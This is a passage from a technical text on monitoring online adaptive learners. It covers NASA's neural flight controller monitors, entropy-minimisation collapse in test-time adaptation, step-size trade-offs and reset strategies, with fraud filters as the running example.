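Small audits are much less useful when fraud is rare. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one fraud. The team can sample flagged and passed payments separately, and a few dozen flagged ones are enough to estimate the share of alerts that are correct. Missed fraud is harder to estimate. If a random sample of 300 passed payments contains no fraud, the team can be 95% confident only that the fraud rate among passed payments is below 1%, ten times the overall rate. To show that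 it is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 labels with no fraud among them.

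## Signs that the learner itself is failing

If the live model's error rises while a frozen reference model's stays low, the learner's updates are probably the cause. But this comparison needs labels, and the learner can do a lot of harm before they arrive. A team can get earlier evidence by checking whether the parameters are settling, how predictions are spread across the classes, and whether each bad update makes the next one worse. A learner is unstable if its updates keep growing, or never settle, after the data have stopped changing. A collapsed learner may settle, but its predictions are useless.

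### An adaptive controller for a damaged aircraft

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System was an experimental controller for a modified F-15, intended to keep the aircraft flyable after damage. In the version Liu and colleagues studied, a neural network trained before the flight predicts how the aircraft should respond to its control surfaces. A separate program estimates the actual response from flight measurements. If a surface jams or breaks, the predicted and estimated responses differ, and a second neural network learns the differences during the flight so that the controller can compensate.

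This second network is the learner. It is a Dynamic Cell Structure, a set of connected cells that grows and rearranges itself to match the shape of the data. In the simulations it received 20 new data frames a second, so no person could check a new version before it took effect. Liu and colleagues therefore placed one monitor at the network's inputs and another inside it.

### The smallest sphere around normal data

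The input monitor has to recognise abnormal data without having seen examples, because nobody can list every way an aircraft might break. Support vector data description does this by finding the smallest sphere that contains the normal data. If the sphere has centre a and radius R, the method minimises R² subject to

‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² for every normal point xᵢ.

The centre is a weighted average of the normal points, a = Σ αᵢxᵢ, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Most of the weights are zero. The points with positive weights lie on the surface of the sphere and determine its position. A new point z is novel if its squared distance from a exceeds R².

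Normal data rarely form a ball. Payments might fall into two groups, small ones by day and large ones at weekends, and a sphere around both would also include a lot of empty space. The method deals with this by replacing ordinary products of points with a similarity score,

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²),

which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones. The point z is now novel if

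1 − 2 Σ αᵢK(z, xᵢ) + Σ Σ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) > R².

The last sum doesn't depend on z, so the test checks whether z is similar enough to the points that define the boundary. A small s makes the boundary follow the data closely, which catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms. The operator can also set a threshold for tolerating points somewhat beyond the boundary, but Liu and colleagues warn that this threshold needs thorough testing in each field.

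Computing time was an obstacle because the standard method's running time grows with the cube of the number of points, n. Liu reduced this to n^(3/2) × log n with a "decompose and combine" strategy. Going from 800 to 8,000 points then multiplies the running time by about 40 instead of 1,000.

A novel point may still be a brief sensor error. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (Liu, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) separates such transients from real failures by the duration and size of the novelty, and keeps the transients away from the network so that it doesn't train on noise. But the first frame of a real failure can look just like a glitch, so a filter that waits for more frames delays the learning that the aircraft needs.

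### A quantity that should fall as the learner settles

The monitor inside the network uses an idea from stability theory, the Lyapunov function. This function, V, assigns a number to each state of a system. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else nearby, and must never rise as the system moves. The height of a ball settling in a bowl behaves roughly like this. If V never rises, a system that starts near the resting point stays near it. If V always falls, the system also approaches that point.

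For example, suppose a learner has a single parameter θ, whose best value is θ*, and each gradient step multiplies the gap between them by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c measures how sharply the loss curves. Let V be the square of the gap. With ηc = 0.5, each update divides V by four, and after ten updates V is about a millionth its original size. With ηc = 2.5, each update overshoots θ* so far that V grows by a factor of 2.25, and after ten updates V is more than 3,000 times its original size.

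In use, nobody knows θ*, so monitoring requires a measurable substitute for V. Liu and colleagues built four "Lyapunov-like" functions, which compare distances within the network with the corresponding distances in the data. They used four because the network combines two learning rules and because the functions differed in how strongly they reacted to different data.

The best value also moves when the world changes. If a stabilator jams, the gap widens at once and V jumps, even though the learner is working perfectly. A rise in V alone therefore doesn't show that the learner is failing. The time V takes to fall again is more informative. In the example with ηc = 0.5, five updates remove 99.9% of the jump, so if V is still high after 50, there is good reason to suspect the learner.

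### A validity index for each output

Lyapunov-like monitors suit a network that learns from one new point in every control cycle. *Monitoring techniques* argues that they are not effective when the network learns from a stored buffer of data, and instead uses a validity index, which measures confidence in each output. Liu computes the index from statistics collected while the network adapts, and reports that it indicated regions where the network fitted badly because data were sparse or learning was inadequate.

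An ordinary confidence interval (an illustration, not Liu's formula) shows why both problems can affect a single number. The margin around a local average is roughly 2s/√n, where n is the number of training items in that region and s is the typical size of their errors. With 100 items and s = 0.1, the margin is 0.02. It rises to 0.10 if there are only four items, or if there are still 100 but the errors are five times as large.

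For a fraud filter, an index like this would give a useful warning about a kind of payment the filter has hardly seen. It would miss a scam that copies ordinary payments, because the filter has plenty of old data about those and fitted them well. The index can't show where the learner's training data has gone out of date, at least until new labels arrive.

### Two simulated failures

Liu and colleagues tested the first two monitors in a flight simulator. Each data frame combined sensor readings, such as speed and altitude, with the three response errors the network had to learn. The researchers fitted the sphere to 800 frames, or 40 seconds, of normal flight. They then ran two simulations of about ten seconds and introduced a failure at frame 100 of each. In one, the left stabilator (a horizontal tail surface that moves as a whole) locked at +3 degrees. In the other, the right aileron (a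 hinged surface on the wing) lost half its area.

| | Locked stabilator | Half-missing aileron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty after frame 100 | High | Higher |
| Lyapunov-like functions | Spike at frame 100 | Spike at frame 100 |
| Return towards zero | Within about 50 frames (2.5 seconds) | Slower |

Both monitors reacted at the right moment, and they reacted more strongly and for longer when the damage was more serious. This is encouraging, but two runs are little evidence of how often the monitors would work. A detector that caught only 22% of failures would still catch both about 5% of the time. The normal flight before the failures lasted about five seconds per run, which is far too short to reveal a false-alarm rate of one an hour. Both failures were abrupt and severe, which makes them the easiest kind to detect.

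A more basic problem is that the learner didn't fail in either run. Both faults were in the aircraft, and the network adapted to them. The simulations therefore show that the Lyapunov-like functions rise when a fault changes the aircraft and fall as the network adapts. Liu and colleagues conclude that the monitors can track the network towards a stable or an unstable state, but the simulations tested only the stable case. Testing the unstable case would require a network that fails to settle, ideally in an undamaged aircraft, so that the novelty detector had nothing new to detect.

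### What happened in the air

NASA began flying a later version of the controller in 2006. This version used a simpler network that multiplies each input by an adjustable weight and adds the results, so the flights didn't test the monitors designed for the Dynamic Cell Structure. They did show how an adaptive controller can go wrong in practice.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes flights in which the left stabilator was deliberately frozen while two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft. The pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (unflyable). Adaptation did not consistently improve the handling. It generally helped the response in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. But with two of the three frozen positions, one pilot rated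 sideways control during fine tracking a 7 because the aircraft had begun to roll from side to side in a pilot-induced oscillation. In such an oscillation, the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's movement and make it larger.

They traced one of these oscillations to a weight that fed rolling motion into the pitch control. In their model of the aircraft, a larger value of a second weight would have cancelled the harmful effect, but that weight hardly changed during the manoeuvre. The designers had added dead zones, which make the network ignore small errors, and set them at 120% of the errors seen in fairly aggressive simulated flying. The errors during the oscillation were smaller than that, so the network did not learn from them. A monitor that only checked whether the second weight had settled would have found nothing wrong.

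The pilots were also adapting. With the stabilator frozen and without the network, one pilot's ratings improved from 6 and 5 on his first attempt to 3 and 3 on a later flight. This left much less room for the network's adaptation to show an improvement, and it makes any comparison depend partly on the order of the flights.

Burken, Hanson and colleagues (2009), in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, explain how some of the oscillations sustained themselves. In slightly simplified form, each weight W followed the rule

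rate of change of W = −G × (Z × B + L × |Z| × W),

where B is the weight's input, Z is a learning signal calculated from the control error, G sets the speed of learning, and L pulls the weight back towards zero. For one input, B and Z came from the same error and usually had the same sign, so its weight tended to grow in one direction. Delays of 0.05 to 0.06 seconds between the network and the flight computer meant that some error always remained. The growing weight made the controller react more strongly, which led to oscillations. These caused more error, and the weight grew faster still. Eventually the oscillations could continue even after the pilot stopped moving the stick.

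All this happened in a design with a Lyapunov proof that the weights and the tracking error stay bounded. The flights don't contradict the proof, because a bound can be too high to be useful. In the rule above, W stops growing when it reaches B/L, which is 10 if B = 1 and L = 0.1. If the aircraft starts to oscillate at a weight of 3, the weight can stay within its bound and still make the aircraft hard to fly.

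The revised controller dropped the troublesome input, simplified the dead zones, slowed learning during large manoeuvres and made old weights decay. For fine tracking with a frozen stabilator, the average rating was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first adaptive version and 3 with the revised one. In a rolling manoeuvre, the largest error was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation and 7 with the revised version. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data. Because they made the changes together, the ratings don't show which change helped most.

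### Better tracking with less margin

A third set of flights shows that a learner can look better and become less safe at the same time. Bosworth (2008), in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports tests in which NASA made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, the small wings near the front, responded to the airflow. Here adaptation clearly helped. With one severe setting, the phase margin rose from 17 to 46 degrees. (This margin measures how much extra lag a control loop can take before it starts to oscillate.)

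The weights did not clearly settle, however. They kept changing as the pilots flew more manoeuvres, especially with the larger simulated failures. When a pilot repeated a test in which he moved the stick back and forth faster and faster, one weight reached its limit. The aircraft's response now matched the desired response more closely, but its margin at high frequencies had shrunk, and it now tended to resonate at a little over two cycles per second.

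An error monitor would have recorded an improvement. The learner couldn't correct the problem either, because its learning signal contained only the error, not the stability margin. Bosworth suggests including the margin in the adaptation. Similarly, a fraud filter could lower its error rate by relying more and more on one input, such as the country code. Its average error would look good until that field failed, so a team that cares about this risk has to measure it separately, for example by testing the filter on old payments with the field removed.

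### The safety monitor that flew

The monitor used in flight was much simpler than a Lyapunov function. It limited what the network could command, regardless of the network's internal state. Larson, Burken and colleagues show in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* why fixed limits on the aircraft's movements were not enough. They inserted a fault that made the network suddenly command a sharp pull-up. The fixed limit switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. A similar fault in roll never tripped the limit.

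Their replacement, the floating limiter, kept the peak to about 2.3 g. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues (2006) describe how it works in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. The limiter has a narrow window inside wide outer limits, and the network's command can change at any rate within that window. The window slowly follows the command. If the command moves too fast, it reaches the edge of the window, where the limiter holds it back. If it stays at the edge too long, the system switches the network off. The system also switches the network off immediately if the command crosses an outer limit.

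This design allows the large, slow corrections that a damaged aircraft needs but blocks sudden ones. It caused no unnecessary shutdowns in normal flying but switched the system off a few times when pilots flew aggressively. Bosworth also attributes the only safety shutdowns to very aggressive stick movements. The flights that produced the oscillations show the design's limits, since a network can make an aircraft unpleasant to fly without very large or very fast commands.

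The same idea would work for the share of payments that a fraud filter flags. If the filter normally flags 2%, the team could let the share vary between 1% and 3% and allow that range to shift by 0.2 percentage points a day. A jump to 6% would hit the upper limit immediately. The limiter wouldn't reveal the cause, but it would prevent the full effect of an unexplained change from reaching every customer.

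### How entropy minimisation feeds on its own errors

In the flight controller, one weight grew because its input and its learning signal came from the same error. Test-time adaptation by entropy minimisation has an even tighter feedback loop, because the learning signal comes entirely from the model's own predictions. Schirmer and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly documented complete collapse, with accuracy close to zero, and that it often happens silently.

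The mathematics is easiest to follow with two classes. Let p be the predicted probability of fraud and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds, which is positive when fraud is the likelier answer. A gradient step that lowers the entropy pushes z by an amount proportional to

z × p × (1 − p).

This formula does not use the true label. The step raises p when it is above 50% and lowers it when it is below, so the model becomes more confident in whatever it already predicted. The effect is zero at exactly 50%, largest at about 82% confidence, and small again near certainty.

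If every item had its own parameters, this would only make each prediction more extreme. But items share parameters, so a step that makes some predictions more confident can change others. Suppose a filter reviews payments that another system has already marked as suspicious, and 40% of them are fraudulent. The filter gives every fraudulent payment a 73% probability of fraud and every genuine one 27% (log-odds of +1 and −1), so it classifies them all correctly. It can adapt only an offset, which it adds to the log-odds of every payment, and its learning rate is 1.

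The frauds push the offset up and the genuine payments push it down, but there are more genuine payments, so the offset drifts down. As it does, the frauds' probabilities move closer to 50%, which weakens their upward push and speeds up the drift. After about 14 updates, the frauds' probabilities cross 50%, and from then on the frauds push the offset down too.

| Offset | Labelled fraud | Average predicted probability of fraud | Average confidence | Size of gradient | Error rate |
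| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 45% | 73% | 0.04 | 0% |
| −0.5 | 40% | 36% | 74% | 0.09 | 0% |
| −0.9 | 40% | 29% | 73% | 0.12 | 0% |
| −2 | 0% | 14% | 86% | 0.16 | 40% |
| −4 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 0.07 | 40% |

By the last row, the filter classifies every payment as genuine and misses every fraud, with an average confidence of 98%. Yet its own measure of performance, average entropy, has improved greatly, falling from 0.58 to 0.10.

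The outcome depends heavily on the starting confidence. If the filter had begun with 92% confidence in each answer, the offset would have settled at about −0.5, with every answer still right. Confident predictions resist the drift because a payment that starts at 92% at first pushes back harder as its confidence falls towards 50%, whereas one that starts at 73% pushes back less. This helps explain why collapse is a particular danger after a severe shift, when a model is likely to be unsure of many of its answers. Real networks have far more parameters than this example, so the exact numbers don't apply to them.

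### The warning signs of collapse

The table also shows what three common warning signs can and can't do.

Falling class diversity is the most direct sign, but counting labels gives no early warning of it. The share of payments labelled fraud stays at 40% until the collapse, by which time the average predicted probability has already fallen from 45% to 29%. Teams should track this average as well as the count, since it requires no labels and little computing.

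A large gradient means that the model is changing quickly. In the example, the gradient's size quadruples on the way to collapse and then falls. A team that checks it only after the collapse would see a small gradient and might conclude that the learner had settled normally. Gradient size is therefore useful only if the team records it throughout.

The learner's distance from its original parameters, measured here by the size of the offset, keeps growing and stays large afterwards, so it's harder to miss. But a large movement may mean that the learner is correcting itself, and a learner that fails to respond to a real change won't move at all. ERICS, the detector that tracks parameter changes, has the same limitations.

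None of the three signs proves collapse. Diversity also falls when fraud becomes rare, and a large gradient may come from a single strange batch. The team can separate these causes by keeping a fixed set of old payments, with a known mix of classes, and running each updated model on it. These payments don't change, so any change in the predictions must come from the updates. If the model used to label 40% of the set as fraud and now labels 5%, a drop in today's fraud can't explain the difference. If the set has labels, the team can also check whether the new predictions are worse, though only for the old kinds of payment.

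The arithmetic shows why these signs should appear, but not how often they would raise false alarms, and a suitable threshold will depend on the model and the stream. Experiments directly support a different signal, the label-free risk monitor of Schirmer and colleagues, which detected a collapse they had caused with a very high learning rate. A collapse forced within a few steps is easier to detect than a gradual decline over weeks.

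A collapse to a single label is harder to detect from the error rate when fraud is rare. With 1,000 equally common classes, a model that gives every item the same label is right 0.1% of the time, which is obvious once labels arrive. When fraud is as rare as in the bank data, a filter that starts labelling every payment "genuine" may even improve its error rate, because it no longer raises false alerts. For such a filter, a drop in the number of flagged payments is a much better alarm than any error rate.

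### Agents that adapt through notes and instructions

Some systems adapt while all their weights stay fixed. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a task. Such an agent can save notes about earlier cases and read them again later, or rewrite the instructions it works from. An agent that investigates suspicious payments might save the note "this merchant's refunds are normal" and consult it the next time. In the notation used so far, the model at time t is

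fₜ(x) = f(x; θ, mₜ),

where θ stands for the fixed weights and mₜ for the stored notes and instructions. The agent is still an online adaptive system, because fₜ changes whenever mₜ does.

An agent that saves its decisions can also reinforce its own errors. If it wrongly records that a merchant is honest, it may approve the merchant's next payment because of that record, then save the new decision as further support. As with entropy minimisation, no true label enters the loop.

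Repeated rewriting can make things worse even without any new cases. Suppose 10% of the notes contain a wrong verdict, and each time the agent condenses its notes, every verdict has a 2% chance of being reversed. After k rewrites, the share of wrong verdicts is

0.5 − 0.4 × 0.96ᵏ,

which is 23% after ten rewrites and 45% after 50. These rates are invented. Real notes may degrade more slowly, and feedback from investigators could correct them. But the calculation shows that a small error rate per rewrite, too small to notice in any single check, can ruin a memory over time.

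The earlier signals differ in how well they carry over:

| Signal | For an agent with fixed weights |
| --- | --- |
| Gradients and distance from the original weights | No use, since the weights don't change |
| Lyapunov function | No obvious equivalent for a set of notes |
| Novelty detector at the inputs | Works, and can also check a new note before the agent saves it |
| Share of each answer, such as payments flagged | Works as before |
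| Fixed set of old cases | Works, if the agent can't save notes about them |
| Reference model | Works, using a copy of the original notes and instructions |
| Risk test with delayed labels | Works, if the agent makes each prediction before it learns the outcome |

The amount of changed text is a poor substitute for distance from the original weights, because adding "not" to one instruction can reverse the agent's behaviour and a complete rewording may have no effect.

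Notes are easier to investigate than weights in one respect. If the agent starts to fail on old cases, the team can remove half the notes, rerun the cases, and keep narrowing the search until it finds the notes responsible. This works best when a single note is at fault and takes longer if several interact. Language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, as Gemini 3 Pro did on the fracture images, so the team needs to repeat each case several times before it blames a note. It should also run the reference copy on the same day, because the supplier may have updated the model, in which case θ wasn't fixed.

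## How fast a learner should adapt

A learner that takes large steps follows chance fluctuations in the data, while small steps make it lag behind real changes. The best step size depends on how fast the world changes and how noisy the data are. This relationship is simple enough to derive for a learner with a single parameter.

### The best step size under steady drift

Suppose a fraud team tracks the share of fraud among one kind of payment. After each payment, the true share μ moves by a small random amount with mean zero and variance q. Each outcome y (1 for fraud, 0 for genuine) equals μ plus noise with mean zero and variance r. The learner moves its estimate m a fraction α of the way towards each new outcome:

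new m = m + α(y − m).

This is an ordinary gradient step on the loss ½(y − m)², with α as the learning rate.

Let V be the mean squared gap between m and μ after the learner has run for a long time. Between two updates, drift raises V to V + q. The update then multiplies the gap by 1 − α and adds α times the noise. The drift, the noise and the old gap are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and V stays constant when

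V = (1 − α)²(V + q) + α²r.

For small α, the solution is close to

V ≈ q/(2α) + αr/2.

The first term is the error from lag, which shrinks as the steps get larger, and the second is the error from noise, which grows. Their sum is lowest at α = √(q/r), where the two terms are equal and V = √(qr). With r = 1 and q = 0.0001:

| α | Error from lag | Error from noise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
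| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0505 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0505 |

A step size ten times too large or too small makes the error about five times as large, but one wrong by a factor of two adds only 25%, so rough estimates of q and r are enough. For example, if about 10% of the payments are fraudulent, r is 0.09. If the true share typically wanders by one percentage point over 1,000 payments, q is 0.0000001, and the best α is about 0.001. The estimate will then typically be off by about one percentage point.

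### Streams that are calm and then jump

Fraud usually changes unevenly. It may stay the same for months and then change in a day, so no fixed α suits both periods. While nothing changes, q is zero, so a smaller α is always better. After a jump, a small α is too slow. If the share of fraud jumps from 10% to 30%, a learner with α = 0.001 is still 7.4 points too low on average after 1,000 payments. A learner with α = 0.05 is within about one point on average after 60 payments, but noise typically throws its estimate off by nearly five points even in calm periods.

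Restarting the estimate after each change avoids this compromise if false alarms are rare. Suppose the share switches between 10% and 30% every 90,000 payments, or about four times a year at 1,000 payments a day. The learner averages the n outcomes since its last restart, so its step size shrinks as 1/n.

| Rule | Mean squared error, in units of 0.00001 |
| --- | --- |
| Best fixed step size (α = 0.0017) | 26 |
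| Restart at the moment of each change | 2 |
| Restart after a delay of 70 payments | 5 |
| The same, plus a false alarm every 10,000 payments | 19 |

With no false alarms, restarting cuts the error to about a fifth, even with the delay. Nine false alarms between real changes remove most of that advantage, because the learner discards good data after each one.

### Continuous updates, alarms and windows

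The main argument for continuous adaptation is that it needs no alarm. A drift too small or slow for any detector still moves the estimate, and a badly chosen threshold can't stop the learner from adapting. The drawback is that the estimate always contains some noise. Fast updates also hide drift from a monitor of the live errors. The recovery constant τ used earlier for masking corresponds to 1/α here, so that CUSUM would on average miss the jump to 30% if α were above about 0.006.

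A learner that updates after every item can still adapt slowly. Plain naive Bayes averages over everything it has seen, so after 90,000 payments a new one has a weight of only 1/90,000. This probably explains its poor results in the experiments by Gower-Winter and colleagues, where it had a median rank of 17 among 22 methods. Resetting it on a fixed schedule improved its rank to 12.

Adapting only after an alarm keeps the model fixed in between, so people can test the version that customers are using. It also avoids reacting to noise in calm periods. But small drifts accumulate without any response, and the learner adapts late when the detector is slow and needlessly when the alarm is false. The same experiments are only partial evidence on this approach, because their learners kept updating between alarms and an alarm only restarted them. With naive Bayes, resets triggered by DDM and ADWIN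 had median ranks of 14 and 16, worse than the fixed schedule. With a Hoeffding tree, their ranks were 9 and 12, better than the fixed schedule's 13.

An adaptive window, such as ADWIN's, is a compromise because it grows in calm periods, which reduces noise, and shrinks after a detected change. However, it is slow to detect small changes. By the simple formula given earlier, after 100,000 stable payments ADWIN would need roughly 32,000 more to detect a rise of two percentage points. Until then, its estimate would include outdated payments, although a change this small also does less damage.

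Dropping old data can reduce accuracy. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that retraining on a sliding window both adds new examples and discards old ones that may still be useful. They refitted one random forest on all past items and another on only the most recent ones. The forest trained on recent items was more accurate on the INSECTS stream with abrupt changes (69.8% against 63.2%), but much less accurate on a stream called Yoga (62.9% against 79.0%). A team should therefore test whether its old data still help before setting up alarms that trigger their deletion.

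### Adapting in proportion to the evidence

A learner can also change its pace gradually, without waiting for an alarm. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, do this for a model that receives no labels. Their method, POEM, compares the entropy of each prediction with the entropies the original model produced on old data:

1. Before deployment, record the entropies of the model's predictions on unlabelled old items.
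2. For each new item, compute u, the share of recorded entropies that are no higher than the new one. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Bet on u by multiplying an imaginary sum of money by 1 + ε(u − 0.5). The stake ε lies between −2 and 2 and depends only on earlier items. It tends to be positive when recent entropies have been unusually high.
4. Compute Q(u) = ½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u, look up the recorded entropy at that rank, and take a gradient step that moves the prediction's entropy towards it.

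Suppose a payment's entropy is higher than 80% of the recorded values, so u = 0.8. If ε is 0, Q(u) is also 0.8, the target equals the current entropy, and the model doesn't change. If ε is 1, the target is at rank 0.72, so the model becomes slightly more confident. If ε is −1 because recent predictions have been unusually confident, the target is at rank 0.88, so the model becomes less confident. Entropy minimisation, by contrast, only raises confidence, which is how it can lead to collapse.

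In tests on photographs without any shift, all the methods kept roughly the original accuracy, but the entropy-minimising ones changed the parameters more and tended to make the predicted probabilities less reliable. POEM's ε stayed near zero. On photographs with severe corruptions, such as blur and noise, ε started high and fell as the model adapted. The accuracy results were:

| Method | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
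| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 51.7% | 31.4% |
| TENT | 62.2% | 25.5% |
| EATA, the best other method | 64.1% | 38.6% |
| POEM | 67.4% | 38.9% |

The advantage over EATA is clear for one network and negligible for the other. Bar and colleagues claim only comparable performance over longer streams. Their longer test on a smaller set of images had just 112,500 items.

POEM also reacts to changes that need no adaptation. If fraud becomes more common and the filter is usually less sure about fraudulent payments, the average entropy rises even though the filter handles each kind of payment as well as before. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that changes in class frequencies cause this problem. The bet tests only whether u averages 0.5, so it can miss a change that makes some predictions more confident and others less so by the same amount. POEM's set-up also assumes that p(y|x) stays the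 same, so matching the old entropies gives the filter no way to learn that a familiar kind of payment has become fraudulent.

### Keeping old skills and staying able to learn

A learner can be stable in the sense used so far, with steady estimates and settled parameters, and still fail in two other ways. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill while learning a new one, as when a fraud filter learns new scams and no longer recognises last December's. Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn anything new, so a filter with this problem can't learn next month's scams.

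A fixed step size makes a learner forget old data. In the running estimate above, each new payment multiplies the weight of old data by 1 − α. With α = 0.001 and 1,000 payments a day, everything older than ten days has a combined weight of about 0.005%. A large model forgets less evenly, because some of its parameters may matter only for December payments and hardly change during the rest of the year.

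One remedy is to make important parameters harder to change. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, add a penalty to the loss,

λ × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²,

where θ̄ᵢ is an average of parameter i's past values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, an average of squared gradients, measures how strongly the loss depends on that parameter. Moving a parameter with F = 4 by 0.5 costs 1 × λ, while the same move costs only 0.0025 × λ if F = 0.01. The learner can therefore still adapt through parameters that mattered little before.

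They tested the penalty as part of a larger method, described below, on four kinds of image corruption that returned 20 times. On the last visit, accuracy was 43.0% with the penalty and 41.2% without it. The average gain over all visits was only 0.6 points. Without labels, F measures importance for the model's own predictions, so the penalty can preserve mistakes as well as skills.

Loss of plasticity needs a different remedy. Many units in neural networks output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. If updates push z below zero for every input, the unit's output and gradient are both zero, so further training can't revive it while its inputs stay the same. A network with many of these dead units has less capacity to learn, even if its learning rate is unchanged. The team can give a dead unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, which lets it start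 learning again without changing current predictions.

A team can test for the two problems separately. Running the model on old labelled cases reveals forgetting. To check plasticity, the team can train a copy of the current model and a freshly initialised one on the same new labelled cases. If the fresh model ends up clearly better on further new cases, the current one has probably lost some of its ability to learn. (Papers on test-time adaptation often use "plasticity" more loosely, for how readily a model changes.)

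### What happens on long runs

The step-size formula assumes that the noise averages out to zero. This is roughly true for labelled outcomes, but test-time adaptation learns from the model's own predictions, whose errors can repeatedly push the parameters in the same direction. A smaller step then only delays the damage, and a short test may end before it appears.

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much longer test, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each run has 7.5 million photographs in which one kind of corruption gradually replaces another, while the difficulty stays roughly constant. The table gives the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 network over nine runs at each difficulty level.

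| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| TENT | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Of the existing methods that update the network's weights, only EATA didn't end up below the unadapted model, and even EATA fell below it with a vision transformer (38.5% against 42.0% at medium difficulty). ETA had shown no problems on an older benchmark a tenth as long. A simpler method that only re-estimates the normalisation statistics for each batch stayed above the unadapted model at every difficulty level. It carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so errors can't accumulate.

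RDumb is ETA with the model reset to its original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. It works because ETA reaches its best accuracy quickly, after about 200 steps, and then declines more slowly. In a separate test of reset intervals, accuracy was 42.1% when resetting every 125 steps, 46.7% every 1,000 steps, and 46.4% every 2,000 steps. Within that range, resetting too early therefore lowered accuracy more than resetting somewhat too late.

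Averaging the model over time does not solve the problem either. In many methods, a "student" network learns from the predictions of a "teacher", whose weights slowly follow the student's. With the usual setting, the teacher moves 0.1% of the way towards the student at each step, so after 10,000 steps the original weights contribute only about 0.005% of the teacher. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, compared this with a teacher that never changes. With a loss that rewards the student for matching the teacher, the student's accuracy was:

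| Teacher | One pass through the corruptions | 20 passes | CCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (unadapted model) | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Slowly updated | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Frozen | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |

In another experiment, a teacher that moved ten times more slowly beat the frozen one over 20 passes but did much worse than it over 100. A team that relied on the shorter test would have chosen the wrong step size. The result supports Schirmer and colleagues' description of test-time adaptation as a temporary solution. However, a frozen teacher suits corrupted photographs better than fraud. Blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label, but a teacher trained before a new scam appeared will keep labelling the scam as genuine.

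In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) found a similar delayed failure when the same conditions kept returning. The RoTTA method improved accuracy during the first few of 20 cycles, then became less accurate than the unadapted model. Their alternative, PeTTA, measures how far the network's internal features have moved from their original positions. As the distance grows, it slows the updates and strengthens the pull towards the original weights.

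PeTTA therefore adapts more slowly after a sign of change, whereas POEM adapts faster. Both responses can be reasonable, because a large distance may reflect either a necessary correction or accumulated error. PeTTA's caution also limits how much it gains from adapting. In tests by Lim and colleagues, it scored 22.6% on the medium CCC runs, above the unadapted model's 16.9% but far below the 39.4% of ETA with periodic resets.

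### When to reset

A fixed reset schedule ignores whether the model is in trouble. Lim and colleagues instead reset when predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. For each batch, they average the model's raw scores, turn the average into class probabilities p̄ₖ, and compute

C = Σ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ.

C is the negative of the entropy, so it rises as the predictions concentrate. In the earlier example of a collapsing fraud filter, the average predicted probability of fraud fell from 45% to 2%, which would raise a measure of this kind from −0.69 to −0.10. The system resets when C exceeds its running average. It restores only the layers nearest the output, where corruption tends to begin, and restores more of them the further C is above that average.

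Lim and colleagues added this scheme to ROID, an existing adaptation method, and compared it with full resets every 1,000 steps:

| Resets added to ROID | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| Full, every 1,000 steps | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| Partial, when C is high | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The paper's headline improvement of 44% is the relative gain on the hard runs, from 15.4% to 22.2%. The average gain over the three levels is 3.8 percentage points. When the length of each corruption varied unpredictably, fixed resets slightly reduced ROID's accuracy on a hard run, while adaptive resets raised it by about five points.

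It is less clear how much of the gain comes from good timing. The researchers tested this by replacing the adaptive rule with a reset every 20,000 steps. That interval is much longer than RDumb's 1,000, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of adaptive timing. Lowering the alarm threshold caused more resets in a model that was adapting correctly, yet it improved accuracy on the one stream they tried. This suggests that frequent partial resets help even when the model is not about to collapse. False alarms are therefore less of a concern for this method, but the result doesn't show that C detects collapse accurately.

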